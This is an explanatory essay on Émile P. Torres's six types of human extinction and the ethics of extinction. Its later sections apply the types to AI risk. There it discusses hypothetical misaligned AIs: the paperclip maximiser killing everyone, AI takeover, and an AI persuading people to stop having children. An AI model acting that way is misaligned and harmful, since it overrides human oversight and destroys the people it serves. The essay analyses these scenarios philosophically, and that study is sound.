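# Émile P. Torres's six types of human extinction

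## Why "human extinction" needs defining

People who write about human extinction use the term for several different events. The American philosopher Émile P. Torres sorts these events into six types: demographic, phyletic, terminal, final, normative and premature extinction. In *Human Extinction*, Torres (2024) discusses the definition before the ethics. This order matters because nobody can say whether extinction would be bad without knowing which type is meant.

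Torres (2025) argues in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that when two people agree we should avoid human extinction, their agreement may be only superficial. One might want Homo sapiens to go on existing, while the other would be content to see it replaced by descendants of another kind, perhaps genetically engineered, perhaps machines, so long as they had certain valuable properties. The second person could spend a career helping to build the species that replaces ours and still say that we should avoid human extinction. The first would find that work repugnant.

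"Human extinction" is ambiguous partly because "human" has two definitions. The narrow definition includes only Homo sapiens. The broad one also includes any descendants that meet some condition, often that they have a moral status comparable to ours, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake about as much as ours do. Humanity in the broad sense could therefore survive the disappearance of Homo sapiens. According to Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, most people have the narrow sense in mind, while many futurists use the broad one.

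The meaning of "extinction" is no more settled than that of "human", even under the narrow definition of "human". A population might fall to zero temporarily or permanently, and it might or might not leave a successor. Torres (2023) counts "at least six distinct types" of human extinction in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argues that nobody can tell whether humanity has gone extinct without knowing what humanity is. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. Homo sapiens survives, but without complex language, art or science. A biologist would record no extinction, so anyone who feels that humanity has ended must think of it as more than a species, perhaps as a set of abilities and achievements. This reverses the case with two people, in which humanity was supposed to outlive Homo sapiens.

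### The people in the dispute

The second of the two people has real counterparts among transhumanists and longtermists. Transhumanists want to use technology to turn human beings into "posthumans", who would live indefinitely and think far better than anyone now alive. Longtermists hold that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, and some are also transhumanists. Writers in both groups often describe what they fear as existential catastrophe, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or otherwise. Finneron-Burns notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would apply the term to a future in which a small population "ekes out a miserable existence", even though humans would still exist.

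Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The two use the label critically, treating the seven movements as one bundle with a shared vision of re-engineered or digital people spreading through space. Torres was a transhumanist, longtermist and effective altruist for roughly the first decade of their career, and is now one of longtermism's most outspoken critics. The taxonomy can be useful even to someone who rejects that criticism, because a longtermist who hopes for posthuman successors also needs to distinguish a future with such successors from one with none.

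The first part of Torres's *Human Extinction* (Routledge, 2023), "Existential Moods", is a history of the idea that humanity could die out. Torres argues that for most of Western history, almost nobody thought it could. The doctrine of the Great Chain of Being ruled out the loss of any species, since a gap in creation would have been a flaw in God's work, and Christians expected the end of the world to lead to eternal life. Both beliefs weakened only in the nineteenth century, which helps explain why philosophers have so little settled vocabulary for the subject.

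The second part, "Existential Ethics", is about whether extinction would be good or bad, right or wrong. ("Existential" here means relating to existence.) This part opens with Chapter 7, "What Is Human Extinction?", followed by four chapters on what earlier and recent thinkers thought about the moral question.

Torres returned to the framework in three papers dated 2025. "On the extinction of humanity", in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, elaborates it in general terms. A paper in the *Canadian Journal of Bioethics* applies it to a case in which an artificial superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, kills everyone. The third, in the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, introduces the main ideas to health professionals.

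### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

Torres divides extinction into two stages, Going Extinct (the process of dying out) and Being Extinct (the state of no longer existing that follows). The distinction resembles the one between dying and being dead. A person may dread the pain of dying and feel nothing about the nonexistence afterwards, or may dread both.

A thought experiment by the British philosopher Derek Parfit shows why the split matters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. He took each to be worse than the one before, and asked whether the greater difference lies between peace and the first war or between the two wars.

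With a population of 8 billion, the 99% war kills 7.92 billion people and the 100% war kills 80 million more, so the difference in deaths is greater between peace and the 99% war. Most people also consider this the greater difference overall, and Torres suggests that they are thinking of the harms of Going Extinct. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because survivors of the 99% war can rebuild and generations can follow them, while after the 100% war there are never any more people.

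Survey evidence supports the claim about most people. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and British students. The respondents thought that human extinction needs to be prevented, but they did not find it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which humanity could recover. More of them found extinction uniquely bad when asked about an animal species. So people can see a special loss in the end of a species, but in the human case something else draws their attention, probably the deaths themselves.

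### Three views of what happens when the last person dies

Nearly everyone accepts that extinction would be bad at least to the extent that it caused suffering or cut lives short against people's will. Torres calls this the consensus view and sorts moral theories by what they add to it. The differences can be shown on a graph that plots the badness of a week-long catastrophe against the number of deaths. The line rises as people die, and the theories disagree about what happens to it when the last person dies.

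- On equivalence views, the line levels off. Extinction is bad only through Going Extinct.
- On further-loss views, it jumps. Being Extinct is bad too, because of what is lost afterwards.
- On pro-extinctionist views, it falls. Being Extinct is better than continuing to exist.

To apply the graph to Parfit's wars, let D be the badness of everyone's death and L the badness of Being Extinct, and suppose, as in the simplest version of the graph, that badness rises in proportion to deaths. The difference between peace and the 99% war is then 0.99D, and the difference between the two wars is 0.01D + L. For an equivalence theorist, L is zero, so the first difference is 99 times the second. For a pro-extinctionist, L is negative. Parfit's verdict holds only if L is greater than 0.98D, which means Being Extinct must be almost as bad as everyone's death, or worse. Someone can therefore hold a further-loss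 view and still disagree with Parfit, by thinking that Being Extinct is only moderately bad.

Longtermists usually think L is enormous. In 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion people might still be born if humanity lasted another 10 million years, assuming a constant population of about 5 billion and lifetimes of a century. Some longtermists add people living in computer simulations across the reachable universe and arrive at 10^58 or more. If each of those lives would be worth living, and if a life that never begins counts as a loss, the deaths of 8 billion people are negligible by comparison. Equivalence theorists reject the second assumption. They argue that nobody would be left to suffer from humanity's absence, and that a person who never exists cannot be harmed by never existing.

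Lost lives are only one kind of further loss. Some philosophers point to art and science, or to unfinished projects such as a complete theory of the universe. Others point to the loss of what may be the only beings able to act for moral reasons. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen expresses the underlying thought without relying on large numbers. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference seems to be that others will survive them.

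A peaceful extinction shows how the three views differ more clearly than a catastrophe does, since on all three a violent end would ordinarily involve terrible harm. If everyone freely decided to have no children and the last generation died of old age, equivalence theorists would see nothing bad in this. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian who counts only benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist, concluded that we have no duty to keep the species going. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian who cared about total happiness, thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm, would welcome a peaceful extinction of this kind.

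According to Torres, most pro-extinctionists, who hold the third view, accept the consensus view and condemn any extinction brought about by killing. Benatar, for example, allows only what he calls a "dying-extinction", through people not having children. Someone can also call extinction better without calling it good. The philosopher Simon Knutsson holds that an empty world is the best possible one but declines to say that it would be good.

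The public's view is harder to determine. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that between 66% and 70% of respondents in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within the next century would be bad, while between 6% and 9% thought it would be good. Respondents judged a painful extinction worse than a painless one, but on average they thought even a painless one would be bad. Their view of painless extinction supports a further-loss view less than it seems to, because an equivalence theorist can also object to a painless extinction if it kills people before their time. Respondents' reasons are better evidence, because two of the most strongly endorsed were the loss of all human progress and a failure of our duty to future generations, and neither is about the pain or early deaths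 of the people who die.

The choice among the views affects practical priorities. If L is huge, slightly reducing the chance of extinction can be worth more than a large, certain benefit to people alive now. Torres cites the longtermist Nick Beckstead, who argued that, other things being equal, saving lives in rich countries should take priority over saving lives in poor ones because people in rich countries are better placed to protect the far future. An equivalence theorist does not have this reason to favour one life over another.

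The three labels also depend on how "humanity" is defined. Under the broad definition, a transhumanist who dreads the loss of a posthuman future holds a further-loss view. Under the narrow one, Torres would class the same person as a pro-extinctionist, because Homo sapiens would probably not survive in a world that posthumans ran. That label fits transhumanists who want our species replaced, but Torres says many are merely indifferent to its survival. It fits them less well, because being indifferent, or expecting posthumans to crowd us out, is not the same as believing that Being Extinct would be better.

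### Torres's own position

Torres calls themself an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications". They oppose extinction by catastrophe because of the suffering and death, and they think people underestimate how much of both there would be. The death of billions is too large to imagine, and the victims might also suffer from knowing that nobody will come after them, which victims of lesser disasters do not. Torres calls this the no-ordinary-catastrophe thesis. It lets an equivalence theorist treat an extinction-causing disaster as worse than people would judge from its death toll, without counting Being Extinct as bad.

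In a footnote to the Canadian paper, Torres denies being a pro-extinctionist but admits to some sympathy with three arguments for that view: that existence is inherently bad, that the world is full of misery, and that humans are destroying the biosphere. Torres is also sympathetic to some further-loss views, including one they call humanism. According to the publisher's summary of the book, Torres thinks that dying out would be terrible in most cases but that the result "might be, on balance, good", which sounds closer to pro-extinctionism than the later papers do.

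The *AMA Journal of Ethics* paper lists among its key concepts that extinction-causing catastrophes differ "in kind, not just degree" from other catastrophes. This is hard to reconcile with the Canadian paper, published a month earlier, in which Torres writes that equivalence theorists like themself see only a difference of degree. In the body of the AMA paper, the claim depends on whether Being Extinct is a source of badness, which is the point in dispute, so the Canadian paper is the better guide to what Torres believes.

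## The six types and how to tell them apart

In the Canadian paper, Torres offers a minimal definition that can be used to tell when Being Extinct has begun. Human extinction has occurred if there were "tokens" of the type "humanity" at some time T1 and there are none at some later time T2. A token is an individual member, as each dodo was a token of the dodo. If H(t) is the number of members of humanity alive at time t, extinction requires only that H(T1) > 0 and H(T2) = 0.

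This leaves open who counts as a member and whether the population stays at zero, and it leaves out what happens afterwards. The six types fill these gaps. In the definitions below, "we" and "humanity" mean Homo sapiens.

- Demographic extinction: the number of living Homo sapiens falls to zero, whether or not for good.
- Phyletic extinction: Homo sapiens ends by evolving into another species.
- Terminal extinction: Homo sapiens disappears entirely and forever, with or without successors.
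- Final extinction: terminal extinction happens, and we have no successors that take our place.
- Normative extinction: we have successors, but they lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.
- Premature extinction: humanity ends before it has reached some goal or fulfilled its potential.

The definitions of terminal, final and normative extinction closely follow Torres's 2023 essay on AI and extinction. The definitions of demographic, phyletic and premature extinction are paraphrases.

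According to Torres, terminal extinction is what most people mean by "human extinction". There is little need to distinguish it from final extinction in everyday talk, because people who imagine our species ending seldom imagine anything replacing it.

### Six questions in order

Anyone can classify a scenario by working through six questions.

1. Has the number of Homo sapiens reached zero? If not, no extinction of any type has happened. If so, the extinction is at least demographic.
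2. Did the species die out, or did it change into another? If it changed, the extinction is phyletic.
3. Is the loss permanent? If so, the extinction is terminal.
4. Are there successors? If the loss is permanent and there are none, the extinction is final.
5. Do the successors have what they ought to have? If not, the extinction is normative.
6. Had humanity reached the goal in question? If not, the extinction is premature.

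Torres discussed the last four types in the same order in *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller*, an October 2023 episode of FUTURES Podcast.

The first question excludes any future in which Homo sapiens survives, however grim. Torres points out that posthumans might keep some of us, perhaps in a pen, as we keep sheep. That would not be an extinction of any type. The virus that Finneron-Burns imagines would not cause one either, since Homo sapiens survives it.

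Final extinction entails terminal extinction, which entails demographic extinction. Neither entailment works in reverse, since a population can fall to zero and recover, and a species can vanish for good and leave successors. Phyletic extinction cannot be final, because the species evolves into a successor and final extinction requires that there be none.

If Homo sapiens has permanently disappeared, it may have left no successors (final extinction), successors that lack something they ought to have (normative extinction), or successors that have everything they ought to have. The taxonomy has no separate name for the third outcome, which many transhumanists hope for.

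These relations also connect the six types to the broad definition of humanity. Suppose humanity includes both Homo sapiens and any conscious successors. Once Homo sapiens has permanently disappeared, humanity in this sense has ended if there are no successors (final extinction) or if none of them are conscious (normative extinction, with consciousness as the missing attribute).

Final extinction is harder to identify if our successors also die out. Suppose conscious posthumans replace us, then die out a thousand years later without successors of their own. Homo sapiens did have successors, so under a literal reading of the definition its extinction was not final, but humanity in the broad sense has ended. The simplest remedy is to ask the questions again about the posthumans.

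Premature extinction can overlap with the other types. Whether an extinction is premature depends on what humanity had achieved by the time it ended, so a final or normative extinction may or may not be premature.

### Reaching zero

Conservation biologists use much the same test as the first question. According to the *extinction* entry in the glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of biodiversity, a species is extinct when all its individuals have died. The entry also describes a species as "functionally extinct" when its numbers are too low for it to be functionally important, even though some members may still be alive. Under the minimal definition, humanity is not extinct while even one person is alive, because H(t) is still above zero.

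A population can be doomed long before it reaches zero. Torres notes that a population below the "minimum viable" size, which may be anywhere from 150 to 40,000 people, would not have enough genetic diversity to persist. Fertility below the replacement level would also eventually end the species, so extinction by childlessness could happen even if some people kept having children.

Replacing a generation takes about 2.1 children per woman. If women have 1.5 on average, each generation is about 71% as large as the one before. Starting from 8 billion, the population would fall below 40,000 after about 36 generations and below 150 after about 53. At 30 years to a generation, the two estimates put the point of no return roughly 500 years apart.

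If nobody had any children, that point would come much sooner, with far more people alive. After about fifty years, the youngest women would be too old to conceive naturally, while a few billion people might still be living. Extinction would then be certain without some new way of producing children. But the last person might not die for another seventy years, and until then humanity would be Going Extinct without yet Being Extinct.

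### Changing into another species

Evolution can bring the number of Homo sapiens to zero even while the species' descendants live on. Biologists call this phyletic extinction, or pseudoextinction. It happens when a whole species changes so much over many generations that biologists classify its later members as a new species.

When evolution proceeds by branching, part of a species becomes a new species while the rest carries on as before, so the old species still exists alongside the new one. If the old species later dies out, it does so in the ordinary way.

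Phyletic extinction is hard to date. A species that dies out goes extinct when its last member dies, even if nobody records it, but a species that evolves into another has no obvious last member. A million years contains 40,000 generations of 25 years each, and in gradual evolution the children in each generation would seem to belong to the same species as their parents. Biologists often ask whether two populations can interbreed to decide whether they are one species, but they cannot apply that test to populations that lived hundreds of thousands of years apart. They have to choose where to draw the line, and two biologists who rely on different traits may choose differently without either being wrong.

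The beginning of a species raises the same difficulty. The publisher's description of Torres's book puts the age of Homo sapiens at 300,000 years, but there was probably no single day on which a mother of another species gave birth to the first Homo sapiens. T2 in the minimal definition therefore has no exact value for phyletic extinction, but comparing the two ends of the lineage could still show that one species had replaced the other.

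Some readers of Torres use "phyletic extinction" more loosely. In *La dictadura del futuro*, Mantella (2026) contrasts phyletic extinction, the end of a particular species, with normative extinction, the end of one or more properties that we consider important. An asteroid that killed everyone would cause phyletic extinction in this looser sense. The contrast suits Mantella's purpose of asking whether our species matters apart from what it can do. But it omits the difference between dying out and changing, without which phyletic extinction hardly needs to be a separate type. Mantella also allows normative extinction while Homo sapiens survives, which Torres's definition in terms of successors does not.

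### Coming back

For an extinction to be terminal, H(t) must be zero at every time after T2. Whether the last person's death marks a terminal extinction therefore depends on everything that happens later. For centuries, people could safely assume that the dodo's extinction was permanent because nobody could reverse it. That assumption would be less safe for a species that left behind its DNA and equipment for using it.

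Suppose Homo sapiens dies out and, a thousand years later, someone or something recreates it from stored DNA. If the recreated people belong to our species, the extinction was demographic but not terminal. Someone who thinks of a species as an unbroken line of descent might deny that they do, however similar their genes. On that view, Homo sapiens ended for good when the last of us died, and the recreated people are its successors, so the extinction was terminal but not final.

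### Five scenarios

The table applies the questions to five scenarios, on the assumption that Homo sapiens comes back only in the third and has successors only in the fourth.

| Scenario | Demographic | Phyletic | Terminal | Final | Normative | Premature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid kills everyone | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the goal was unmet |
| Everyone stops having children, and the species fades out over about 120 years | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if the goal was unmet |
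| The species dies out, and someone later recreates it from stored DNA | Yes | No | No | No | No | Depends on whether the recreated people can still reach the goal |
| Genetically altered posthumans outlive the last Homo sapiens | Yes | No, if the two species lived side by side | Yes | No | Depends on what the posthumans ought to have | Depends on whether the posthumans' achievements count |
| Humanity ends after completing everything it set out to do | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |

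The asteroid strike and the gradual dying out through childlessness get identical answers, although an equivalence theorist would call the first a horror and might see nothing wrong with the second. Apart from phyletic extinction, the types describe the outcome and leave out how it came about. The essay *Not all extinctions are equal* lists questions that help fill this gap: how much suffering the process involved, whether the people affected consented, whether anyone designed the outcome, whether they reached the decision by legitimate means, and whether the extinction is reversible. Only the last question overlaps with the six types. A full description of an extinction therefore needs both its type and an account of Going Extinct.

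The posthuman scenario comes from Torres's 2023 essay. In it, genetic engineering produces, within one or two generations, a new species whose members perhaps no longer age, and the remaining Homo sapiens eventually die out. Torres classes this as terminal but not final extinction. It is not phyletic in the biologist's sense, because the old species lives alongside the new one before dying out. If every parent chose altered children, leaving no unaltered line, the case would be much closer to phyletic extinction. It would also be easier to date than a natural phyletic extinction, since the change would take decades instead of hundreds of thousands of years.

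### What counts as a successor

Torres describes successors in two ways. The definition of final extinction refers to successors "that take our place", but later in the same essay Torres calls a successor "anything that succeeds or comes after us", which includes even a misaligned AI that has killed everyone. The later description is very broad. If rats that outlived us counted, final extinction would require the end of almost all life on Earth. The earlier description is narrower, but it doesn't specify what our place is or how much of it a successor has to fill.

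If an asteroid killed everyone and the descendants of crows built cities 20 million years later, they would arguably take our place. Whether they would continue humanity depends on how humanity is defined. Torres quotes Bostrom's definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include the crows' descendants if they were intelligent enough. On that definition, humanity would have disappeared for 20 million years and come back, so its extinction would have been temporary.

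The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Torres also quotes, count other beings as humanity only if they are our descendants and have at least comparable moral status. The crows are not our descendants, so on this definition humanity ended with the asteroid. Greaves and MacAskill do accept non-biological descendants, so descent must include some relation other than biological parentage, presumably that between a maker and what it makes. Anyone using the definition must also decide how close the relation has to be.

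A successor might also have to inherit something from us. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value, and that if climate change or an incurable virus brought us close to extinction, it might be useful to envision a successor able to preserve and hand down that value. Crows that knew nothing of us would not easily fit this description, but they might come closer if they dug up our libraries and continued our unfinished work.

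### Who sets the normative condition

Torres defines a normative extinction as one in which our successors lack an attribute "that one considers to be very important". Whether one has happened therefore depends on who is applying the term. Two people can agree on every fact about a successor species and still disagree about whether a normative extinction has happened, if one requires only consciousness and the other also requires a certain moral status. Torres describes the attribute as something that successors ought to have, which sounds more objective, but the definition includes no way to decide between rival lists of attributes.

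Torres illustrates the condition with two worlds, ours and one whose inhabitants run experiments, write poetry and cheer for their favourite teams exactly as we do but have no conscious experiences. Philosophers call such beings "zombies". If zombies succeeded us, anyone who thinks that nothing has value without consciousness would call it a normative extinction and consider it no better than leaving no successors. Someone who values the poetry for its own sake might disagree.

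Since the zombies behave exactly as we do, an observer could not tell them from us by their behaviour. A normative extinction of this kind could therefore happen without anyone being able to confirm it, whereas a demographic extinction could, at least in principle, be confirmed by counting.

The choice of a normative condition also affects the boundary between normative and final extinction. If unconscious beings replaced us, Torres would call them successors and the extinction normative. Someone who defines a successor as conscious would say that we had none and that the extinction was final, though both might think the outcome equally bad. To compare their classifications, readers need to know which requirements each person includes in the definition of "successor" and which they keep for the normative condition.

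### Premature by what measure

The goal that makes an extinction premature could be almost anything. Mantella reports that Torres would find it a shame if humanity died out before science had produced a complete picture of reality that could explain and predict, because finishing that work would bring a kind of closure. Mantella adds that Torres treats this as a preference, not a moral claim, so one can call an extinction premature without implying that it would be wrong.

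Other writers have listed more goals. Torres quotes I. F. Clarke, who in 1971 described humanity's unfinished business as world peace, universal prosperity, the rule of law and the brotherhood of man. Extinction after science was complete but before world peace would be premature by Clarke's measure but not by the scientific one. The fifth scenario in the table avoids this conflict only by assuming that humanity has a single list of goals.

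It is harder to judge whether humanity has fulfilled its potential than whether it has completed a project. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of extinction risks, cites Bostrom's definition of existential risks, which covers both "premature extinction" and a drastic and lasting loss of potential. A scientific theory might one day be complete, but if humanity's potential includes every happy life the universe could support, that potential would remain unfulfilled as long as there was enough energy to support another one. Any extinction before the energy ran out would then be premature, so the word "premature" would not distinguish between realistic cases.

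One could also measure prematurity in years. Sagan's estimate of future lives assumed that humanity might last another 10 million years. If we could expect to survive that long, our 300,000 years so far would be about 3% of our total lifespan, and extinction this century would be very premature, whatever we had achieved by then.

Whether our extinction is premature also depends on whether work finished by our successors counts. If posthumans replaced us and completed our science, someone who only wanted the theory found would have no regrets for that reason, while someone who wanted Homo sapiens to find it would still say that our species had ended too soon.

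## Applying the types to claims about existential risk and AI

Warnings about extinction are often only one sentence long and seldom include a definition of the term. A reader can work out what a warning means in four steps.

1. Find what "human" covers: Homo sapiens alone, or Homo sapiens and some of its descendants.
2. Name the type of extinction. If the wording fits several types, list them all.
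3. Ask whether the harm lies in Going Extinct or Being Extinct.
4. See what the claim supports. If the harm is the deaths of people now alive, preventing a disaster that would kill 99% of them is nearly as important as preventing one that would kill everyone. If the harm is the loss of everything afterwards, it may be far less important.

Suppose someone proposes a Mars colony as insurance against human extinction. The colonists would be Homo sapiens, at least at first, and the colony is meant to prevent terminal extinction. It would save nobody on Earth, so the harm it is meant to prevent must lie in Being Extinct. An equivalence theorist would therefore have little reason to fund it.

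### A misaligned AI that kills everyone

Torres's main AI example is a well-known thought experiment about a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Engineers tell a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI is not hostile to people, but it kills everyone to use the atoms in their bodies, then goes on making paperclips.

Torres classes the killing of all humans by an AI that only makes paperclips as terminal extinction, because Homo sapiens would be gone forever, but not as final extinction, because the AI would be a successor. It is also normative extinction, because such a successor would lack almost everything we would want a successor to have. Torres calls the killing "a technological case of parricide".

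This classification depends on Torres's broad sense of "successor". If a successor has to take our place, a paperclip factory may not count as one, in which case the extinction would be final. The extinction would also be final if the AI did not outlast us. For example, it might release a lethal virus and then lose electricity because nobody was left to run the power stations.

Now suppose the AI is conscious and has a moral status at least equal to ours. If those are the attributes a successor ought to have, the extinction is terminal but neither final nor normative, although just as many people have died. If the AI is instead unconscious but makes scientific discoveries and composes symphonies, anyone who thinks a successor must be conscious would call this normative extinction too.

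| What replaces us | Equivalence view | Further-loss view | Pro-extinctionist view |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unconscious AI that makes paperclips | Bad because of the suffering and deaths | Bad because of the deaths and of almost everything lost afterwards | The killing is bad, but the world may be better afterwards |
| An unconscious AI that pursues science and art | Equally bad | Bad because of the deaths and the lost happiness, though science may continue | The killing is bad, but the world may be better afterwards |
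| A conscious AI of high moral status | Equally bad | Under the broad definition of humanity, perhaps no further loss; under the narrow one, the loss of our species | The killing is bad, and the rest depends on whether the AI's existence is better than ours |

For an equivalence theorist, how bad our extinction is depends on how the AI causes it, not on what the AI is like. In the Canadian paper, Torres imagines an AI that attacks with drones and engineered pathogens, one that kills everyone instantly and painlessly, and one that persuades everyone to stop having children. An equivalence theorist would condemn the attack and would presumably accept the persuasion if the arguments were good and nobody was coerced. Their verdict on instant death may depend on whether they agree with the Greek philosopher Epicurus that death cannot harm the person who dies.

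Further-loss theorists have to say which loss they mean. Torres points out that, under a broad definition of humanity, a massacre by a sufficiently humanlike AI would be "more like genocide than omnicide" (the murder of everyone), because humanity would survive it. The philosopher Günther Anders feared that extinction would inflict a "second death" on people who had already died, since nobody would remember them. A conscious AI that studied our history could prevent that, but it could not replace the family celebrations and other human activities whose loss troubles the philosopher Samuel Scheffler.

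Pro-extinctionists would disagree about extinction caused by AI. An environmentalist who wants humans gone for the sake of other species gains nothing from an AI that turns forests into paperclips. A pessimist who objects to suffering might prefer an unconscious AI to a conscious one, because it cannot suffer. Such a pessimist would not see the lack of consciousness as a defect, and so would not call the result normative extinction.

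### Two warnings from 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a 22-word Statement on AI Risk. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They called on the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The statement does not use the word "human", but its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war favours the narrow definition. People fear both because they kill people, and neither would ordinarily replace us with a successor, so the natural reading is terminal extinction. The signatories gave no reason why extinction would be bad, so someone who fears only the deaths could sign alongside someone concerned about the loss of trillions of future digital people. The statement supports making the risk a priority, but not treating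 extinction as far worse than a disaster with a few survivors.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and one of the most pessimistic people in the debate, was more explicit. In *Time* magazine in 2023, he predicted that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under conditions like the current ones is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Readers can understand this prediction without a theory of humanity. The extinction would be at least demographic, and it would be terminal unless something later recreated our species. Whether it was also final would depend on whether the AI counted as a successor.

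The harm Yudkowsky names is the killing, so an equivalence theorist who believed the prediction would have strong reason to join the warning. Torres agrees that such killing would be terrible but is "quite skeptical" that it will happen. The prediction is also conditional on someone building such an AI under current conditions. It supports not building one, but it does not include a probability that someone will.

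### Definitions that let humanity outlive our species

The paperclip-making AI would fit Bostrom's definition of humanity, "Earth-originating intelligent life", if a machine can count as life. It could then kill every human being without causing human extinction in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom could still call the result an existential catastrophe because of the lost potential.

In a 2013 paper, Bostrom explained "premature extinction" as extinction before reaching the goal of technological maturity, roughly the point at which humanity has about as much control over nature as it could ever achieve. An asteroid that killed everyone tomorrow would cause premature extinction. The end of a technologically mature posthuman civilisation would not count as premature, even if Homo sapiens had vanished long before that civilisation matured.

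The broad definition also affects where philosophers discuss the danger from AI. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) discusses asteroids and pandemics in a section on "premature human extinction". It covers AI takeover in a separate section on lasting outcomes other than extinction, even though Greaves and MacAskill think an AI might "eliminate or permanently suppress human beings". Their reason is that an AI might settle the stars with a huge workforce of other AIs, whose lives could matter morally. The future population would then be large, and the question would be how well its members' lives went.

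Greaves and MacAskill still regard takeover as a catastrophe worth spending money to prevent. They assume that AI has at least a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction or worse in the coming century, and they estimate that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk, or 0.001 percentage points. With 10^14 future lives at stake, every $100 would do as much good as saving 100 lives, while $100 spent on malaria bednets would save 0.025 lives.

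The figure of 10^14 lives is for a humanity that stays on Earth and includes no digital people, so Greaves and MacAskill's case for preventing an AI takeover does not depend on posthumans. The case still requires a further-loss view, because almost all of those lives belong to people who do not yet exist.

Ord's use of "human" is harder to define. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, divides existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. He describes extinction as "a world without humans", which sounds narrow, but in passages quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*, he explains that his focus on humanity should not exclude the value of successors to Homo sapiens, and that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Finneron-Burns also observes that Ord describes extinction as leaving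 a world bereft of human flourishing, when he could have written "bereft of humans". Humanity in Ord's sense would still exist in a world of conscious, morally responsible machines without any Homo sapiens.

### What the probabilities measure

Ord estimates about a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years. This is not his estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone, because the definition in EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* also covers futures in which our species survives indefinitely but never fulfils its potential. If 4 of Ord's 10 percentage points came from futures in which an AI keeps people alive but powerless, and the rest from extinction, the chance that AI causes human extinction would be 6%.

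The chance that Homo sapiens will disappear could also be higher than Ord's estimate. If people peacefully gave way to successors he considered worthy, our species would have ended without an existential catastrophe, so his estimate would not include that outcome.

In the *AMA Journal of Ethics* paper, Torres overlooks the difference between human extinction and existential catastrophe. The paper gives estimates of roughly 16% to 30% for human extinction this century and cites Ord, but Ord's overall estimate of 1 in 6, or about 17%, is for existential catastrophe, as AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance ...* (2020) reports.

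Torres's other source for the range is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise that began in 2022. Its organisers did define extinction, as any fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median forecast of extinction by 2100 was 6% among subject experts and 1% among "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

If 4,000 people survived a war, humanity would be extinct by the tournament's definition but not by Torres's minimal one. The tournament's threshold includes some disasters from which humanity might recover. It also includes a case that troubles Finneron-Burns, in which one man and one woman survive but cannot rebuild the population. She doubts that anyone who worries about existential risk would take much comfort from those two survivors. The forecasts help show how likely such a collapse is, regardless of why anyone thinks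 it would be bad.

### Torres's charge of pro-extinctionism

Torres charges that many people who warn about extinction care about final and normative extinction but not about terminal extinction, and that they would accept the permanent disappearance of Homo sapiens if the right successors replaced it. Torres classes such views as pro-extinctionist on the narrow definition of humanity and calls them pervasive in powerful parts of the technology industry. In *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres (2025) repeats the charge against technology billionaires, arguing that many of them see the replacement of humans by digital posthumans as progress.

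Torres quotes Ord's remark that "forever preserving humanity as it is now" may squander our legacy. Torres also quotes Bostrom, who thinks that permanently ruling out any transformative change in human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. These passages show that neither philosopher treats preserving Homo sapiens in its current form as the final goal, but not that either wants our species to end. Bostrom objects to permanently ruling out change, and people could keep that option open while many chose to stay as they are. Ord writes of "us being transformed", which need not involve anyone's early death.

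In a 2017 paper that Torres quotes, the philosopher Derek Shiller goes much further, arguing that we should "engineer our extinction" and let artificial beings take our place. His premise is that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if we sacrifice comparatively little to do so. He argues that we may soon be able to create artificial beings with whatever traits we choose, and with better lives than ours. We should let them replace us, in his view, because they could use the resources that our descendants would otherwise need.

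Shiller calls the argument speculative, but it is pro-extinctionist on the narrow definition. The extinction it recommends is terminal but not final. Someone could resist the argument by denying that artificial beings who do not yet exist have any claim on us, or by holding that our own descendants have a stronger claim.

Yet Shiller's paper argues for extinction. Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, likewise considers digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and he has worried that "AI paranoia" will delay it. So the clearest examples of people who welcome our replacement are not people who warn about extinction.

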